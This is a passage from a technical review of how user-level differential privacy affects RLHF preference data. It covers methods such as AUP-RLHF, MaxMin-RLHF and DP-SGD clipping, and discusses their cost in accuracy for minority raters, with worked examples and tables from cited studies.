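With 50 ratings per person and ε = 1, the advantage disappears. The noise also rises with the number of ratings per person, which seems to contradict the theory. This happens because Zhang and colleagues fixed the total number of ratings in a batch, so more ratings from each person meant fewer people in the batch to mask any one person's ratings.

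These tests were also easier in some ways than working with real feedback. Everyone contributed the same number of labels, while in HH-RLHF about 20 workers supplied most of the data. The film task rewarded a positive tone, which gives users little to disagree about.

### What happens when raters disagree

AUP-RLHF saves noise only if raters resemble one another. Chua and colleagues had already tested the technique it uses to save noise, developed by Asi and Liu, on emails from Enron employees and summaries of books. For most settings, the technique needed less noise than user-wise DP-SGD only if τ was below a tenth of the maximum gradient length. In both datasets, τ was about equal to that maximum, so contributors differed too much for the technique to save noise in most settings. Preference data may be more favourable, particularly when only the last layer of a reward model is trained.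 But data from raters divided over religion could be more like the emails, and the method would then either stop or drop the people who stand out.

A result from November 2026 suggests that disagreement is a problem for any method. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied training in which people's data stays on their own devices and some participants may be malicious. When all participants are honest, they proved that in the worst case the squared error is at least proportional to

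d × G² × log(1/δ) / (ε² × n²)

G measures how much people's data differs. Doubling it raises this minimum error as much as halving the privacy budget would. The minimum does not depend on the number of ratings per person, because in the worst case all of a person's ratings carry the same information. Once a developer knows that rater 17 always wants comfort drawn from faith, another 100 ratings from that rater won't show how many other people want the same.

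Zhang and colleagues assume in their more optimistic formulas that everyone has the same preferences. Real raters probably agree on some things, such as which answers are nonsense, and differ on others, such as how to respond to grief. More ratings per person should therefore help most with the questions people agree on.

Removing outliers may also be a poor way to limit one person's influence. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, points out that it can discard rare averages that matter to the result. Lowy's alternative uses half the people's data to find a rough centre, then pulls distant averages from the other half towards that centre instead of deleting them, and adds noise. Under Lowy's assumptions, no method can have a smaller worst-case error, apart from logarithmic factors. The privacy guarantee holds for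 any data, but the proof of accuracy assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution.

### Why the developer needs identifiers

To average each person's ratings, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person. AUP-RLHF therefore needs rater IDs, or at least random codes in their place, which a developer might otherwise delete for privacy. The codes also have to identify people correctly. Someone with two accounts counts as two people, so their combined privacy budget is twice as large as the developer thinks.

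Group privacy offers a way around this for paid raters, because the calculation needs only a guarantee that nobody contributed more than k records. A labelling company that already knows its workers could select at most k comparisons from each and send them to the developer without worker numbers. The developer could then train with user-level protection without learning which comparisons came from the same worker, though it would have to trust the company to apply the limit correctly.

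In their work on the World Values Survey, Qi and colleagues note that protecting all of a respondent's answers together multiplies the privacy budget by the number of answers. At ε = 1 per answer, a respondent who answered all 94 questions has a total ε of 94. Qi and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice because the records don't identify respondents. Removing IDs makes it harder to connect someone's answers, but it isn't a substitute for protecting them together. It doesn't lower the total, and an attacker who already knows some of a person's opinions may not need an ID.

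### Fewer ratings from more people

For a fixed number of ratings, user-level privacy reduces accuracy less when more people share the work. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons. The privacy part of Zhang and colleagues' lower bound is 3.2 times as large when 1,000 people make 100 each as when 10,000 people make 10 each. With randomised response, the error is 10 times as large for the smaller group as for the larger one.

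Recruiting more people has its own drawbacks. Every worker on the Community Alignment dataset completed ten practice tasks, so if a similar project collected only ten real comparisons per person, half the work would be practice. Some work also needs experts, who may be scarce. For the related problem of estimating an average that could be any size, Lowy cites a proof that with too few people, no method can guarantee a finite error. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the minimum is 39 people, however many ratings each gives. For comparison, OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

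If a few people have already supplied most of the data, the developer can limit how many ratings it uses from each person. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) explains the trade-off. A high limit requires a lot of noise to hide the heaviest contributors, while a low one wastes data. In HH-RLHF, a limit of 100 would leave about 2,000 of the roughly 130,000 comparisons from the 20 most prolific workers. Replacing the rest would take about 1,280 more people contributing 100 comparisons each.

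The best limit on the number of examples per person depends on the privacy budget. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails, where the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows their results for group privacy.

| Emails per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
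| 2 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

At ε = 1, the noise needed to hide ten emails hurt predictions more than the extra data helped. User-wise DP-SGD did best with ten emails per sender at both ε = 1 and ε = 8. After tuning, it was only slightly better than group privacy, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 33.5 at ε = 1. Privacy made predictions much worse with either method.

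*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues at Google, 2024) tested similar methods on a larger model, with 350 million parameters. For the version that samples single records, capping each person's records at the median number per person worked well. The team also proved that this version needs far less noise than earlier calculations suggested. Sampling whole people usually worked better, and both versions beat the model without fine-tuning. The data was Stack Overflow posts and news articles, so the results show that user-level training can be useful, but not how well it preserves preferences.

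A per-person limit is harder to apply when a record concerns several people, like the contractor and the customer behind an InstructGPT comparison. To protect both, the developer would have to count the comparison towards both people's limits. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes an algorithm that goes through the records one at a time and is designed to keep as many as possible without exceeding anyone's limit.

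### Feedback that keeps arriving

A chatbot company may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same users for years. *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy* (Kalinin, Najar and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem, in which someone publishes a running average after every new entry. If one person can contribute without limit, the noise needed to hide their contributions makes the average useless. The researchers therefore require a minimum number of other entries between one person's entries. If someone returns too soon, the system holds back their new entry and publishes the previous average again.

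Suppose a company expects 100,000 ratings. With a minimum gap of 1,000, nobody can contribute more than 100 ratings. A gap of 10,000 lowers the maximum to 10. The main part of the error grows with the square root of this maximum, so the longer gap makes that part about a third as large. The method also makes the noise in successive averages partly cancel out, which works better than adding fresh noise each time. However, the method estimates an average, and retraining a language model every month is harder.

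A company that retrains its model monthly could set a total budget for each person and record how much of it has been used. With a total of ε = 3 and ε = 1 for each model, it could use a person's feedback for at most three models. To maintain that record, it would have to keep an identifier for as long as the person might return. The company could instead train each month's update only on feedback from new contributors. This would draw on each person's budget only once, but the company would still have to recognise returning users to exclude them.

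## Do privacy measures weaken what models learn from rare or minority raters?

Most alignment methods average everyone's preferences, so minority raters can lose out even without privacy protection. The effect of privacy measures therefore has to be judged by comparison with ordinary training. A minority rater may belong to a small demographic group or hold an uncommon view, and these are often different people. Most relevant experiments use either simulated groups with opposite tastes or small classes of images.

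### Majority dominance without privacy

Suppose 10% of raters are religious and choose a religious answer to a grieving user 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses a secular answer 90% of the time. The secular answer then wins 82% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.5 points higher. A reward model trained only on the religious raters would score the religious answer 2.2 points higher. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions wouldn't change either figure.

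Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this. A single reward model learns an average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. For a group whose preferences stand out, the distance between this model and the group's ideal one is at least proportional to

distinctiveness × (1 − the group's share)

Distinctiveness measures how much more the group's choices differ from some other group's choices than anyone else's do. The researchers call this an impossibility result because no amount of data removes the gap. The formula probably understates the disadvantage of being in a small group, since the second factor only doubles as a group shrinks from half the pool to almost nothing.

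Their experiment shows a much steeper decline. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, then trained one reward model on both groups' choices. The table shows how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
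| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At every ratio except 1:1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Judging by the minority's preferences, GPT-4 favoured answers from chatbots trained on the 10:1 data over the original model's only 45% to 46% of the time on three datasets. Alignment seems to have made the chatbot slightly worse for these users, although each test used only 50 prompts.

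MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, tries to prevent this:

1. It starts with a separate reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. It assigns each rater to the group whose model best predicts all of that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats the assignment until it settles.
4. It trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst served.

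With this method, the same groups preferred the new answers 56% to 60% of the time. The grouping requires rater IDs but no demographic data.

MaxMin-RLHF works less well when the minority is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which most raters want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the pool before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority. According to their theory, this is because the error of a group's own reward model depends on how many ratings that group supplied, so a model trained on very few is unreliable.

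Reinforcement learning can add to the problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, rates each answer by comparing its score with those of other answers generated at the same time. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, by Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026), gives an example in which answers typically score 0.8 for majority users and 0.3 for minority users. An answer that scored 0.5 would be unusually good for a minority user, but it could still fall below the average, and training would then discourage it. The researchers instead compare each answer with past scores for the same group. Their version chose the right film in 65.8% of recommendation tests, against 63.8% for ordinary GRPO, but it requires knowing each user's group during training.

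A group's influence on a single reward model depends on its share of the rater pool. If a developer trains separate reward models for different groups, each group's influence depends on its size instead, and so does the damage from privacy noise. Differential privacy (DP) therefore matters most to minority raters when a developer is trying to serve them separately. If a single model already fails to reflect their preferences, privacy noise does them little further harm.

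### What five people can teach a private model

User-level DP also limits what a few people can teach a model together. Suppose five people hold a rare view. Start with a pool that contains none of them, and swap them in one at a time. Each swap can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so five swaps can multiply it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × e^ε × e^ε × e^ε = e^(5ε)

Under differential privacy, k people can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε), ignoring δ. At ε = 0.1, five people can raise the probability of some behaviour in the trained model from 1% to at most 1.65%.

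For fifty people, the factor is e^5, or about 148, which would allow a probability above 100%. But DP also limits how much they can change the probability that the behaviour does not appear. That probability starts at 99% and can't fall below 99%/148, or 0.67%. The guarantee therefore allows fifty people to raise the probability of the behaviour from 1% to as much as 99.3%, which hardly restricts them. The table shows the highest probability that the guarantee allows for a behaviour that would otherwise have a 1% chance.

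| People who hold the view | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.65% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 7.4% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

Fifty people may still have no effect on the model. But at ε = 0.1, five people can't have much effect, however strongly they feel and however many ratings each of them gives. This follows from the definition of user-level DP, so no training method that satisfies it can avoid the limit. A developer that wanted the model to reflect their view would need another source for it, such as a written principle. The limit also applies to any five members of the majority, but the model can learn what those five want from thousands of other raters.

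The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same whether fifty people are half of a pool of 100 or 0.05% of a pool of 100,000. But a single reward model would reflect their preferences quite well in the small pool and not in the large one. If a company had a million raters, even a group making up 0.5% of them would have 5,000 members. The company could hide each person's contribution and still learn what the group prefers, and majority dominance would be a much bigger problem than privacy noise.

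### Estimating an uncommon view

Suppose 10% of raters prefer answer A, and each rater's device randomises their choice at ε = 1. The developer corrects for the flipped labels and estimates how many people prefer A. The standard error of this estimate, its typical random error, is

√(r × (1 − r) / n) / (2p − 1)

Here n is the number of raters, p is the probability that a label is not flipped (73%), and r is the share of labels that favour A after flipping (31.5%). The standard error is about 10 percentage points with 100 raters and 1 point with 10,000. Without privacy, it would be 3 points and 0.3 points.

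With 100 raters, about one estimate in seven would be below zero, and the developer might conclude that nobody prefers A. The same noise affects the estimate for the other 90% of raters, but a result of 80% or 100% would still show a clear majority.

A developer may also want to know what a particular group thinks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters belong to a minority, the developer knows which ones, and each rater makes one choice. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating how often each group prefers A if each group is evenly split.

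| Method | 50 minority raters | 950 other raters |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Noise added to each group's average, ε = 1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Noise added to each group's average, ε = 0.1 | 29 | 2.2 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 15 | 3.5 |

Randomised response roughly doubles the error for both groups. Adding noise to the averages requires access to the raters' true choices, but it works better because the noise, typically about √2/(nε), shrinks quickly as a group grows. At ε = 1, this noise adds almost no error to the minority's estimate. At ε = 0.1, it is large enough to hide the minority's answers, while the estimate for everyone else remains accurate.

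### How clipping mutes unusual choices

DP-SGD also affects minority raters because it shortens ("clips") long gradients before adding noise. A choice to which the model assigned a low probability produces a longer gradient than one to which it assigned a high probability. If a reward model gives A a 90% chance, each rater who chooses A contributes a gradient of size 0.1 to the scores, and each rater who chooses B contributes one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, if 90 people choose A and 10 choose B, the two sides cancel out (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9), and the model correctly settles at 90%.

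If DP-SGD limits every pull to 0.3, the ten people who chose B pull with a total force of 3 instead of 9. The model moves towards A until the other 90 people also pull with a total force of 3, which happens when it gives A a 96.7% chance. It then behaves as if 3.3% of people preferred B, although the true figure is 10%. The error from the limit always favours the majority, so it does not cancel over a long training run as many of the errors from random noise do.

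The developer could raise the limit to 1, the largest possible pull in this example, but DP-SGD would then have to add more than three times as much noise. The extra noise may be acceptable for a reward model like Cho and Sun's, but some clipping is unavoidable when the developer trains the chatbot itself.

AUP-RLHF, the user-level method from Zhang and colleagues, can exclude a small group entirely because it removes outlying raters. Even if five people shared the same unusual preferences, the method could remove all five for being too far from everyone else.

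### What experiments have measured

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models to read handwritten digits after removing most of the 8s, leaving 500 of 5,851. Without DP, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

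The researchers found a similar pattern in text. They trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group. In another test, they trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts and limited how much each user's data could change the model. The private model relied more on very common words. A private model trained on human feedback might similarly learn the most widely shared preferences and miss the rest.

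A group's small size only partly explains why it may lose more accuracy under differentially private training (DP-SGD). *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a test in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an underrepresented one. On two census datasets, however, the minority did not always lose more. The effect also depended on the type of model and on how hard each group's data was to learn.

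Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping does most harm by changing the direction of training. It shortens some people's gradients and leaves others alone, so the average points in a different direction, as in the example with the pull of 0.3. They tested a method that multiplies all the gradients in a batch by the same factor and clips only those that are still too long. A factor of one-third would reduce the pulls in the example to 0.033 and 0.3, and the model would still settle at 90%. But noise can more easily drown out shorter gradients.

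On digits where the 8s made up about 1% of the training data, the results were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary DP-SGD, ε = 5.9 | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| Scaling all gradients equally, ε = 5.9 | 92.0% | 65.5% |

This method treats every example alike, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. An earlier version discarded very long gradients. Esipova and colleagues warn that discarding them can increase unfairness, because they often come from underrepresented groups. The same concern applies to AUP-RLHF's removal of outliers.

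DP can also help small groups under some conditions. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, compared ordinary training with group-robust training, which concentrates on whichever group the model serves worst. One task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos, where blond men were a small group. In ordinary training, DP at ε ≈ 1 widened the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 56 to 77 points. In group-robust training, it narrowed the gap from 51 to 6 points, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. The researchers think group-robust training needs something to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, and that the noise did this.

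They report that DP made group-robust training fairer on four of five datasets, but this overstates the benefit. On one of the four, a set of blog posts, the gap shrank from 0.078 to 0.077, a change far smaller than the variation between runs. On another, a set of American product reviews, the overall score fell from 0.90 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and groups can become more equal because the model performs badly for everyone.

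The newest of these studies, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), tested VaultGemma-1B, a small Google model that used DP with ε = 2 throughout its initial training. In one test, the model was given pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether they expressed a stereotype. The model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 58% of pairs, compared with 63% and 64% for two similar models without DP. Results for free-form writing were mixed. In two other kinds of test, the models mostly did little better than chance, so those results are almost no evidence about bias. The comparison models came from a different training family or were twice as large, so DP may not be the only cause of the difference. A model that has learned fewer stereotypes about Muslims has also not necessarily learned what Muslim raters prefer.

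None of these experiments tests minority raters in RLHF. Gao and Yang's DPPrefSyn comes closest, because it applies DP to human preferences and sorts them into clusters. Gao and Yang found that using several clusters gave a better average win rate than using one, but their main results do not show who benefited. A search of arXiv found no experiment that trains a model on human preferences with DP and reports results for minority raters separately. A useful test would compare one reward model with separate models for each group, with and without DP, and measure accuracy for each group. Community Alignment would be a good dataset for this.

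### When minority raters withdraw

Deleting raters' data can reduce a minority's share of the rater pool even if no noise is added. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 raters belong to a minority, and 40% of them and 10% of the others withdraw. That leaves 30 minority raters and 855 others, so the minority's share falls from 5% to 3.4%. Uneven withdrawal is plausible because people who could lose a job or a friendship over their opinions have more reason to worry about a record of them.

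With a single reward model, this withdrawal would change very little. If the two groups disagree as they did about the grieving user, the minority's preferred answer was already behind the secular one, and the gap would grow only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. A separate reward model for the minority would lose 40% of its data. Even before any privacy noise is added, the typical error in the minority's average would rise from 7.1 to 9.1 points.

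The developer could restore the minority's original weight by counting each remaining member 1.5 times as much as other raters. To do this, it needs to know only which group each remaining rater belongs to and how large each group originally was, which it can keep as an anonymous total. But reweighting assumes that the people who left had the same preferences as those who stayed. If the most devout raters were the most likely to withdraw, the remaining 30 would misrepresent what religious people want.

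A developer that has removed all IDs and group labels might not notice the loss. It would know that 115 people had asked for deletion, though it might not be able to find their ratings. It would not know that a sixth of those people came from a group that makes up a twentieth of the pool.

### The raters who are easiest to identify

Minority raters would not necessarily be better off without differential privacy, because they are also the easiest to identify, like the only respondent from Tonga in PRISM, and may be harmed the most if they are identified.

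Trained models may also expose small groups more. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example. Groups for which a model was less accurate generally had weaker privacy (a higher ε). In a test that classified faces by gender, the average ε was 35% higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Membership inference attacks confirmed that these groups were at greater risk.

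Attempts to serve a minority better can increase this risk. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that fairness requirements can give minority members' data more influence on a model, which makes that data easier to detect. MaxMin-RLHF might have this effect, since a few people's ratings can steer the whole chatbot's training if those people belong to the worst-served group.

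Datta and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that differential privacy in the 2020 US census reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average. Random noise alone would make some counts too high and others too low, so a fall in the average suggests a bias in how the Census Bureau processed the noisy counts. Such errors can affect whether a community gets money for a road or a school. A developer that adds noise to feedback should likewise check whether later steps, such as discarding every group that looks too small, introduce bias.

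Privacy protection can also benefit minority raters by persuading them to take part. Suppose that strong protection would keep all 50 minority raters in the pool of 1,000, while only 30 would stay without it. The average of the 50 would have a typical error of 7.6 points with noise at ε = 1, compared with 9.1 points for the 30. With randomised response, the error would be 15 points, so the extra raters would not make up for the noise. This comparison leaves out that raters who trust the system may reveal preferences they would otherwise hide. Collecting more cautious answers would not uncover those preferences.

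### Ways to preserve a small group's influence

Recruiting more minority raters is the most reliable remedy, because it increases both the group's size and its share of the pool. A minority needs 238 members to make up 20% of a pool with 950 other raters, and 20% is the level at which MaxMin-RLHF began to work well. At ε = 0.1, the typical error in the group's average would be about 7 points, compared with 29 points for a group of 50. However, recruiting people by religion or ethnicity in Europe would normally require their explicit consent, and some groups have few members who want the work.

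Recruiting more minority raters is better than counting the same people's ratings several times, because each new recruit has a separate privacy budget. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD's guarantee no longer holds if a developer repeats or overweights some records. If every minority rating counts five times, one person can move the model up to five times as far. The developer then has to add five times as much noise or accept much weaker privacy for these raters.

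Separate reward models can stop the majority from outvoting a group, and each model can use the full privacy budget ε if each person's data goes into only one of them. Gao and Yang apply the same principle to single records in DPPrefSyn's clusters, but their method would probably discard a cluster for the 50 minority raters because it would be too small. A developer could also use the remaining clusters equally often, instead of in proportion to their size, without any further loss of privacy, because the reward models are already private. Even so, one chatbot trained on contradictory preferences would average them again, unless it had information about which kind of user it was talking to.

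Mukherjee and colleagues developed a method that needs less data from each group. It assumes that people share most of their values but weight them differently. It learns a common set of traits from everyone's ratings, then only a few weights from each group's own ratings. It improved win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest gains for small minorities. The researchers did not test it with DP, but the two should work well together, since noise does less harm when a group's data is used to estimate only a few numbers. The method would still miss a preference that nobody outside the group shares.

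Group-robust training can also use DP. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, proved that for the worst-served group, the extra error compared with the best possible model is at most about

√(p/K) + p√d / (K × ε)

where p is the number of groups, K the total number of records and d the number of values the model has to learn. The second part is the cost of privacy. If a developer divides the same records among ten equal groups instead of two, the first part becomes 2.2 times as large and the second five times. Treating every combination of age, religion and country as a separate group would therefore be expensive. The result covers simpler models than chatbots and protects one record at a time. It also assumes that the developer can draw as many new records as it needs from every group, which is the very thing a developer with 50 minority raters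 can't do.

Finally, a developer could give minority raters a larger privacy budget than everyone else. If the other 950 raters have ε = 1, a minority of 50 would need ε = 19 for their average to have equally little noise, and ε = 19 guarantees practically no privacy. A smaller difference might be acceptable if raters chose it after a clear explanation. But it would still mean weaker protection for people who may need it most, and anyone who saw a rater's privacy setting could guess that the rater belonged to the minority.
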